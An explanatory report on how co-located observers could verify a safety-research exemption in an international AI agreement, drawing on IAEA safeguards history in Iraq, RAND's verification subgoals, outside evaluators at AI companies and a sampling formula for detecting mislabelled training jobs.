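# What co-located observers can verify about AI research, and why they cannot rule out hidden programs

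## Safety research exemptions and the observers meant to keep them honest

In an agreement to limit AI development, states promise to restrict work on more powerful AI. No such agreement is in force, but drafts exist, and they leave some work unrestricted. Research on making AI systems safe is the obvious candidate. A safety research exemption is a clause that allows otherwise restricted AI work when it serves safety, defense or evaluation (testing what a system can do). A laboratory can abuse such a clause by passing off prohibited work as exempt. One proposed remedy is joint staffing, in which a rival state or an international body places co-located observers in the laboratory to work alongside the local staff and check that the laboratory keeps to the agreement. The state whose laboratory they watch is the host state, and the state or body that sends them is the observing state.

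How much observers can verify depends on where the cheating happens. On-site misuse is prohibited work inside a laboratory the host state has reported, or on that laboratory's machines. A hidden program is prohibited work done elsewhere by an unreported team on unreported chips.

### What an agreement would limit

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. People often measure stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. To build a leading AI system, companies connect thousands of chips into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one task, and house it in a data center.

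A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well at its task. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers then do post-training, which is further training that shapes the model's skills and behavior. Using the finished model is called inference.

A declaration is a host state's formal report of its AI sites, chips, projects and staff. It gives the other side something to check, but it can leave things out even if everything in it is true.

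In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

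Limits on hardware alone would not work for long, because algorithms improve. By the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and training it would no longer require approval. A single invention can reduce the computation faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, so it has to distinguish forbidden research from the rest.

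### Why safety research would be exempt

The case for permitting safety research rests on the purpose of the halt. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) with a record of solved problems going back years. That condition could never be met if the halt also stopped alignment research.

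States also have a selfish reason to want each other's safety work to succeed, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control in one country can do damage in another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would also have been a disaster for the United States.

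Proposals differ on how broad the exemption should be. MIRI's draft limits its research ban to work that leads toward superintelligence or would undermine verification, and it explicitly allows safe, specialized uses such as self-driving cars. For training runs in the middle band, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, for example from a fixed list. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes a broader exemption. Its list of permitted training includes direct safety training, such as work that makes models harder to trick into harmful behavior, and developers could use "huge amounts of compute" for it.

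Such a generous exemption matters for verification because it gives a safety laboratory of the kind AI Frontiers describes a lawful reason to keep a large cluster and a staff of skilled engineers. A few theorists with laptops would hardly need watching.

### How the exemption can be abused

Much safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues call these effects "capability externalities" and give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. This makes the model less likely to say harmful things and also makes it a much better assistant. A laboratory that wanted only the better assistant would run the same procedure.

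Evaluation is similarly dual-use. Testers who want to know whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon have to elicit its best performance, and the techniques for doing this also work for other tasks. Observers can't infer the purpose from the hardware either, because a cluster can run robustness training in the morning and ordinary capability training in the afternoon with most of the same code.

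AI Frontiers proposes a test based on results, under which post-training may continue if it improves a chosen safety measure and does not greatly increase capability. This is sensible for a single run, but somebody has to put a number on "greatly", and small gains compound. Ten successive runs that each raise a capability score by 3 percent raise it by 34 percent in total. The test also comes late, because inspectors can only test a model once it and the recipe for making it exist. An observing state would prefer to know each run's purpose beforehand.

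Joint staffing can help observers learn what an experiment is for, which they cannot learn by counting chips. A person who works in the building and knows the field can read the experiment's proposal, the messages about why the last attempt failed, and the result that excited the team, and can ask about them.

Human inspectors are also attractive because they are available now. Engineers have been working on devices that would confirm how a state uses its chips without exposing its secrets, but AI Frontiers accepts the skeptics' point that these are not yet robust against a determined government, which could extract cryptographic keys from the hardware or fake the workloads. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and European experts, also says that the mechanisms it discusses vary in maturity and need more research and testing.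 AI Frontiers would rather send inspectors, as the United States and Russia did for more than two decades, when their inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. That precedent is encouraging about access but less so about the task, because inspectors would have to judge the purpose of a research project rather than count objects.

Host states would give up secrets under this arrangement. Bucknall and colleagues list the dangers of working with a rival on AI safety: the work may expose sensitive information, help the rival catch up, or give it an opening to plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking through staff who change jobs, published papers, bribery and hacking, and that this would remain hard to stop even if companies tightened security. These leaks weaken the objection but don't remove it, because an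 inspector with standing access to the code could read it in order, whereas a thief gets fragments and has to guess at the rest. Host states would probably negotiate for less access, so the reading rights in the published proposals look more like an upper limit than a forecast.

### Embedded auditors and Whole-Lab Inspection

Observers are one tool among several in MIRI's draft treaty, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article IX* would allow an international agency to keep "embedded auditors" in selected high-risk organizations. Its two examples are projects that are difficult to distinguish from restricted research and organizations that used to do AI research. A large safety laboratory might well fit both descriptions.

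The same agency could interview researchers who once worked on restricted topics or now work close to them, and could track their employment and whereabouts. Its reports would go to the treaty's executive council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. A domestic agency in each country would explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and run a secure channel for anyone who accidentally makes a forbidden discovery.

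The article only sketches these measures. It presents them as things the agency "could" do and does not specify how many auditors a laboratory would have or what they could read. The rules on hardware are firmer. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips can do some of the inspectors' work.

Whole-Lab Inspection, the AI Frontiers proposal, puts the observers at the center and says a good deal more about their access. Inspectors from the United States and China would enter each other's frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models, and work next to the employees of laboratories and data centers. They could question staff and examine hardware by hand. They would also have read-only access to

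- corporate communications,
- worklogs,
- code repositories,
- compute telemetry, the automatic record of what the chips are doing.

AI Frontiers compares this to the view that a company's chief information security officer has, but without the power to change anything. It says the inspectors would need little new equipment, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Nobody could read all of that, so the inspectors would have AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, search it for possible violations for a person to review.

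With this access, observers would begin with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether each one is capabilities research. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and monitor how much compute a company spends on running its own models internally. They could also look at which skills the post-training data is meant to teach, which is the most directly relevant check for a safety research exemption. Examples of people trying to trick the model would fit a robustness project, but the company would have to explain why such a project needed a dataset full of hard programming tasks.

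The proposals also differ in who the observers work for. MIRI's auditors answer to an international agency, while the Whole-Lab inspectors come from the rival state. That state may trust its own inspectors' reports more than an agency's, but it also has more to gain from whatever else they learn. For projects outside the inspected companies, AI Frontiers relies on tracking chips rather than on the inspectors.

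### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The steps reported so far between the United States and China would not put inspectors in laboratories. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Shortly before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue was to include sharing testing methods. In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI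 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### An invented host state

The case below and all its figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning. None of the figures is an estimate about a real country.

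A host state has joined an agreement that limits AI development and exempts safety research. It declares 960,000 AI chips and accepts observers at its declared laboratories. The observing state fears a hidden program of 20,000 chips and 300 people at an undeclared site.

Twenty thousand chips, about 2 percent of the declared number, could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours. This assumes that each chip matches an H100, which peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the program gets 40 percent of the peak in practice. The cluster would then perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and in three months it would do about sixty times as much computation as the ceiling allows.

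A staff of 300 is plausible too. The notes to the draft treaty cite David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. If the figure were 10,000, the hidden program would need 3 percent of them.

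## Correct declarations and complete declarations

Suppose the host state declares twelve data centers, listing the number of chips in each and the projects that use them. The declaration is correct if every entry is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement required the host state to declare.

A list can be correct without being complete. Inspectors could visit all twelve data centers on a host state's list, count 960,000 chips, and find that every project matches the state's description, while a thirteenth data center with another 20,000 chips is missing from the list.

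A list can also be complete without being correct. Suppose there is no thirteenth data center, and the list covers every chip and project the host state has. The list would still be incorrect if it described a project as robustness training when the team was training a more capable general model.

Some false entries make a declaration both incorrect and incomplete. If the host state reports 80,000 chips in a hall that contains 100,000, the number is wrong and 20,000 chips are missing from the declaration. If the host state also signs a statement like "these are all our chips", any omission makes that statement false. The distinction between correctness and completeness is therefore clearest when each entry describes a particular site, stock of chips or project.

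Inspectors can check whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists and comparing what they find with what was declared. To check whether it is complete, they have to search places it does not list, without being told where to look. Finding a single undeclared site proves the declaration incomplete, but inspectors cannot prove it complete by visiting listed sites, even if they find nothing wrong at any of them.

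The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and it calls these checks "safeguards". For its first decades, it did well at checking that states' declarations were correct but mostly did not check that they were complete. As a result, Iraq was able to pursue a secret nuclear weapons program while under safeguards.

### What inspectors saw in Iraq before 1991

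Iraq was an early member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. It declared facilities at one place, the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, lists two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store. IAEA inspectors visited them twice a year. The declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

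The inspectors did not see the rest. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection after the 1991 Gulf War, is quoted in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) describing "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been before". He said Iraq did most of its secret development work there. After the war the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty sites, although Iraq had declared only one. The Washington Institute estimates that the program cost $10–15 billion and employed about 20,000 people, and says the IAEA had known nothing about it. Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, writes that the program had escaped detection for a decade.

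The old system worked fairly well for the material Iraq had declared. The first postwar team soon located most of it. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the used, highly enriched reactor fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in farmland, but they readily showed the inspectors the pits and helped them measure what was inside.

Nuclear safeguards began in the 1960s as a service to exporters, who wanted assurance that buyers were using particular materials and equipment peacefully, according to an IAEA (2003) article by Richard Hooper, who managed their later reform. The Non-Proliferation Treaty widened the task to all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors still started from the state's first report. They checked that the report was correct and then kept accounts at each location it listed, tacitly assuming that it was complete.

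*IAEA Safeguards*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, holds that the agency's right and duty already extended to material that states had failed to declare, though its practice was narrower. The Washington Institute says that inspectors had the right to enter only those areas of declared sites that held declared nuclear material. Both accounts can be true if the first describes what the agreement covered and the second describes where inspectors could ordinarily go. Iraq had a duty to report its hidden uranium, but inspectors had no routine way to cross Tuwaitha and look for it.

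### What the 1991 inspections found

The IAEA gained access to the rest of Iraq because Iraq had lost a war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything it had that could be used for nuclear weapons, and authorized the IAEA to inspect known and suspected sites. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material. Nine days later, in a second declaration, it admitted to some material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

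The first team, 35 people, arrived in May. By Thorne's account, the Iraqis had stripped the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha of their equipment. In one area they seemed to have wrecked some buildings further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to cover the traces. Iraq said it had been making transformers at another site, Tarmiya. The inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets there, which made little sense for a transformer factory. They photographed the buildings and left without knowing what the place was for.

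Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis dug up disc-shaped objects buried outside Tuwaitha as soon as the team had gone. Other intelligence pointed to calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. Specialists who had worked on calutrons in the American wartime bomb project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and calutrons seemed to explain the electricity supply there. The team had originally come with a tip about centrifuges, a different enrichment method that Iraq was also pursuing.

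The second team looked for the discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets. Guards at a military camp turned the inspectors away, and when the team got in three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the team arrived without warning at another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

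Under threat of tighter sanctions, Iraq produced a much longer declaration on 7 July. In it, Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to work on separating plutonium. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's own phosphate fertilizer industry. The inspectors found a site on a remote plateau where Iraq had intended to duplicate the Tarmiya plant.

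Even this declaration left out Iraq's work on the bomb itself. In September, again acting on intelligence, the sixth inspection team entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized documents, including a progress report on the design of an implosion weapon. Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in the parking lot for days for refusing to return the papers. In October, Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on making a weapon.

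Intelligence provided the decisive leads, and the inspectors turned them into proof. But the inspectors also provided evidence the agencies had lacked. They had noticed that a building at Tarmiya didn't fit its description, and they supplied photographs of the site. A specialist still had to interpret the evidence, and the prewar inspectors had never visited Tarmiya.

Someone stationed at Tuwaitha would probably have learned more about that site than a visitor who came twice a year. A person who worked there every day might have wondered about the traffic to the other three quarters of the site, but would have learned much less about Tarmiya or the offices in Baghdad. The IAEA set up a permanent presence in Baghdad in 1994, and Baute, who directed its Iraq office, judged this far more effective than sending teams from headquarters. However, those inspectors could also go anywhere at any time,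 so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from living there and how much from unrestricted access. A host state that has not lost a war is unlikely to grant that access.

### The reforms that followed

The IAEA made its first serious attempt to check completeness in South Africa, starting in 1991. Inspectors went through the operating histories of nuclear facilities, compared the declared amounts of material with the agency's other information, and investigated each inconsistency until they could explain it. The work was long and difficult, and it succeeded because the South African authorities cooperated closely. North Korea, by contrast, became less cooperative once problems surfaced. Hooper's IAEA article points out that checking completeness may require access to people and places that the state has no legal duty to provide.

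An AI agreement would face the same difficulty from its first day, because the host state would have been buying chips for years before it signed. The state's first declaration would be the baseline for every later check. If that declaration left out 20,000 chips, inspectors could reconcile the accounts every year afterwards and never notice.

Iraq led to a broader reform called Programme 93+2. In 1995 the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, confirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations. The IAEA (2013) calls this its "right and obligation". Verifying correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted material from its declared activities, and verifying completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared activities.

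The first part of the program used powers the agency already had. For instance, states would report a new nuclear installation 180 days before starting to build it. The older rule let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when the building might be nearly finished.

The second part needed new legal authority, so the IAEA wrote a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. States adopt it in addition to their existing safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, which they had lacked at Tuwaitha. States also have to provide information on the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may take environmental samples away from declared locations, because nuclear work tends to leave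 traces.

Analysis at headquarters changed along with access, and Hooper called the accompanying change in the department's culture "more of a revolution than an evolution". An inspector used to close the accounts one facility at a time. Now a team considers the state as a whole and compares its declarations with inspection results, technical journals, trade publications, satellite pictures and information from other governments.

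Baute thinks that with these powers the IAEA would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, since inspectors could have asked to see the buildings, but Iraq might have moved the work to undeclared sites. Baute's answer is to collect information more widely, including from the many open sources that already existed in the late 1980s. The Washington Institute was more doubtful about technical searches. It estimated that wide-area sampling could detect a small enrichment plant from about thirty kilometers at most, which leaves much of a large country uncovered.

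### The IAEA's two conclusions

The IAEA now issues separate findings on the two questions. The narrower finding is that a state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and the broader one is that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

For the narrower finding, inspectors check that stocks and movements of material match the state's reports, that facilities are designed and used as the state declared, and that every anomaly has an explanation. For the broader finding, the agency also checks whether the state's declarations are consistent with each other, including whether its imports, production and stocks match what its declared program would use and whether its research fits its stated plans. Analysts also examine every plausible route by which the state could get weapons material, including misuse of a declared facility.

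At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 it drew only the narrower one, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. The remaining state received no conclusion because of an outdated clause for states with little nuclear material. Another 31 states had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, and they also received only the narrower conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives nearly the same figures for 2025, with 75 states receiving the broader conclusion and 63 still under evaluation.

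The IAEA has still not drawn the broader conclusion for almost half of the states that have given it extra access under the Additional Protocol. The agency is not accusing these states of anything by leaving their evaluations unfinished, but the delay shows how much harder it is to verify that a declaration is complete than that it is correct. The agency has had the protocol for nearly three decades. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

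Even the broader conclusion is not proof. It means the agency has found no *indication* of diverted material, misused facilities or undeclared activities, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website. The value of that finding depends on how thoroughly the agency could look. From 1991 Iran invited the IAEA to visit any location it wished, and by late 2002 the agency had made four such visits. It agreed the timing, sites and equipment with Iran in advance. To avoid seeming mistrustful, inspectors did not bring satellite positioning devices, so they could not be sure they were at the sites they had asked to visit. The Washington Institute says the visits gave no basis for the clean bill of health that Iran then claimed. A state hosting observers in its best-known safety laboratory would be tempted to make a similar claim.

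Checking that a declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, but it also requires access. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without reports on its affected facilities, and access to verify them, the agency could not conclude that declared material was still in peaceful use. For 2025 it drew no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at key facilities. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that this material includes Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

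### Four subgoals for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, adapts an IAEA framework to AI chips. It deals with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That scope easily covers the hypothetical hidden program of 20,000 chips, but not a rack of seventeen chips, which MIRI's draft treaty would already require a state to keep in a monitored facility.

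Under this framework, organizations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Whoever verifies the agreement then has two goals, each with two parts. The first is to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules, and the second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses.

Subgoal 1.A is to verify that organizations have described their declared uses accurately, which is correctness in the IAEA's sense. For example, if a developer says it trained a certain model on certain data, verifiers would check whether it did.

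Subgoal 1.B is to check whether an accurately declared activity is allowed. A declaration can be correct and complete and still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that honestly declares its training data, which turns out to contain prohibited biological sequences. Another developer might declare a model release and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. Under a safety research exemption, this subgoal would probably cause the most argument, because a laboratory can report a run truthfully and still disagree with the observers about whether it counts as safety research.

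Subgoals 2.A and 2.B together cover completeness. For 2.A, the verifier checks that *declared* clusters have no large undeclared uses. For 2.B, the verifier checks that there are no large undeclared clusters, either inside known data centers (2.B.1) or elsewhere (2.B.2). Iraq had comparable hiding places of both kinds, in the unvisited part of Tuwaitha (2.B.1) and at separate plants like Tarmiya (2.B.2).

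If the declared uses comply and there are no undeclared ones, then all large-scale use complies. Baker and colleagues point out one gap in this argument, which is that violations too small to notice in either category can add up. If the verifier ignores anything below 4,000 chips, a host state could run 3,000 undeclared chips at a hidden site and use 3,000 declared ones for unreported work, giving it 6,000 for a prohibited project. The paper suggests a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each category. Both halves of this scheme would then exceed the 2,000-chip threshold.

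The six layers of verification in the RAND paper do not include co-located observers. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The paper favors checking declarations with technology that protects secrets, and it warns that testing by humans makes confidentiality harder to maintain. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from where an observer works and what the proposals for joint staffing would let that person see.

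| Subgoal | Example of a violation in the invented host state | Can an observer in a declared laboratory help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declared uses are accurate | The laboratory reports robustness training but trains the model on programming tasks | Yes |
| 1.B: declared uses are allowed | The laboratory truthfully reports a safety run that raises capability more than the exemption permits | Yes |
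| 2.A: no undeclared uses of declared clusters | A cluster that is supposedly down for repairs spends those weeks on an unreported run | Partly, for clusters the laboratory uses |
| 2.B.1: no undeclared clusters in known data centers | A locked hall in a declared data center holds chips that are not on the list | Only with access to the whole building |
| 2.B.2: no undeclared clusters elsewhere | A separate site holds 20,000 chips | Not directly |

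For 1.A and 1.B the observer is in the right place, close to the research records and the people who can explain them.

Subgoal 2.A is more mixed. An observer who knows the laboratory's projects can compare them with the records of what its chips were doing, and ask about, say, three busy weeks that no project explains. But the host state has 960,000 declared chips in twelve data centers. One safety laboratory may use only a small share of them, and the observer has no special insight into the rest.

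For 2.B.1, the observer would need to visit the data center. Researchers often work far from the data center that runs their experiments, and permission to read the laboratory's code does not include permission to enter a building in another city. An agreement could grant access to every room of a declared data center, much as the Additional Protocol did for buildings on nuclear sites. This access would be useful whether or not the people using it also worked in the laboratory.

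The 20,000 chips in the example fall under subgoal 2.B.2, where an observer can help only if some trace of the hidden program reaches the laboratory. If this subgoal is the easiest to evade, a cheating host state would evade it, so the arrangement can be only about as strong as its weakest part.

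## What observers can establish inside a declared laboratory

On-site misuse leaves records where observers work, and AI Frontiers says that slipping an unapproved training run past them would be about as hard as taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing. That may well be true of a large, undisguised run. Under a safety research exemption, however, the run might be approved and openly scheduled, and the dispute would be about whether its real purpose matched the stated one.

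### Six levels of access

A host state could grant access in steps, each of which would expose some misuse that the previous step leaves hidden.

An observer stationed in the building can see who comes to work, which rooms stay locked, and whether the staff roughly match the declared list. This would expose crude misuse, such as an undeclared forty-person team, but little else, because a researcher training a prohibited model looks the same as anyone else working at a computer.

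Observers are more useful if staff have to do all their work inside the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research. One is to have researchers work in secure facilities without personal devices, and to check the badge and network records that companies already use to catch employees secretly working a second job.

Observers can learn the reasons behind the work by talking to staff. They can ask two engineers on the same project what would count as success. If one hopes for fewer harmful answers and the other for a better programming score, the project's stated purpose needs a closer look. Observers can also catch honest mistakes by asking questions, and such mistakes would probably be common under a rule as vague as "no large increase in capability". Questioning works less well against people who have agreed on a story.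 Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear for this reason, though some staff may choose to confide in an observer.

Project documents record those reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, would give auditors meeting notes, decision logs, incident reports and internal risk assessments. An observer could use these to follow a project over time and notice, for instance, that a team studying deceptive models had spent its last four meetings discussing faster training.

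Scher also proposes that laboratories register research plans in advance. If a prohibited project were then found, either the verifiers had wrongly approved it or the laboratory had kept it off the register, and the laboratory could hardly call the omission a misunderstanding. Because the laboratory writes its own documents, an observer who relies on them alone can check whether its account is consistent but not whether it is true.

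Code and job logs are harder to fake, because the laboratory needs them for its own work. A job is a single task run on a cluster, such as a training run or a test, and its log typically records who submitted it, when, and with what code and data. Observers can use these records to catch mislabeled work, such as a project labeled as robustness research that trains on programming tasks.

To protect the host's secrets, Scher suggests that an AI system screen all the code and report only what bears on compliance. He considers this difficult because outside inspectors would have to confirm that every required screening took place, and the system would have to be competent and hard to trick. The code on file might also differ from the code that ran. A cryptographically signed ledger, another option Scher mentions, would at least stop the laboratory from secretly rewriting its code history before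 an audit.

Chip-use records show how many chips were busy and for how long. Observers can use them to find a run missing from the job log, or a permitted job that grew to fifty times its planned size. The records don't show what a job was for. Scher thinks classifiers that use signals such as power draw could help enforce a simple ban on training, but he expects most realistic research restrictions to be harder to enforce this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even adding up a company's chip use is technically challenging, and that less thorough audits will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

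Internal messages are the best evidence of intent. A safety run may raise a programming score by accident, but a message asking a colleague to file the run under robustness would be hard to explain innocently. Messages can also reveal a plan to mislead the observers. Reading them is the most intrusive form of access, and careful people can evade it by talking in person.

An observer with only the first three kinds of access depends on what people in the laboratory choose to say and write. With code, logs and chip records, the observer can compare those accounts with what the machines did. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites a rule from professional auditing that an auditor with less than some minimum of access can offer only "limited" assurance, not "reasonable" assurance. For a safety research exemption, the minimum is probably the code and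 job logs, since mislabeling training is the most obvious way to abuse the exemption.

Even with full access, observers could not establish everything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Brundage and colleagues' four-level scheme for AI audits. The top level, which they call "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Observers from a rival state would have to prepare for such deception from the first day.

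### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders access to internal information, which gives some idea of what a host will grant voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done much of this work. When it reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the exercise involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations.

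METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

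Redaction would matter less under a treaty if observers could report confidentially to their own government. More worryingly, Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Observers policing an exemption for safety research would want that information. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but the episode shows how easily a voluntary host can narrow an inspection, so a treaty would have to give observers the right to carry out this check.

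The arrangement closest to joint staffing began in October 2026, when a METR team received what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

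OpenAI has been more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements it signed in November with four outside assessors. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model), but only what each assessment requires. For instance, METR's first alignment assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

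Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Under a similar rule, treaty observers could get leads from conversations but would have to prove them from records.

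These arrangements show that a company can keep working while hosting outsiders at close quarters. They are weaker evidence that observers would detect cheating, because the evaluators came to study models and risks with the company's cooperation.

### The chance of finding misuse in a sample

A busy laboratory submits many more jobs than a few observers can examine, so the observers can review only a sample. They may also examine a prohibited job and mistake it for safety research. A simple formula combines these two limits.

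Let *k* be the share of jobs that are misuse, *q* the chance that a reviewer recognizes a misuse job on examining it, and *n* the number of jobs reviewed. A job picked at random is misuse with probability *k*, so one review exposes misuse with probability *kq* and fails to with probability 1 − *kq*. If the reviews are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *kq*)ⁿ. The chance *P* that at least one succeeds is therefore

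P = 1 − (1 − kq)ⁿ

Suppose a declared safety laboratory in the invented host state submits 10,000 jobs a month, and 100 of them (1 percent) are prohibited capability work. Observers review 200 jobs and recognize a prohibited job half the time they see one. On average they see two and recognize one. By the formula, their chance of recognizing at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the prohibited work continues for three months and the observers draw a new sample each month, the chance of detection rises to 95 percent.

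The result depends heavily on *q*:

| Chance of recognizing a misuse job (q) | Chance of detection after 200 reviews | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 299 |
| 50% | 63% | 598 |
| 25% | 39% | 1,197 |
| 10% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 5% | 10% | 5,990 |

Halving the chance that an observer recognizes disguised work roughly doubles the number of reviews needed to find it. An observing state would therefore gain about as much from observers who are twice as likely to recognize such work as from twice as many observers.

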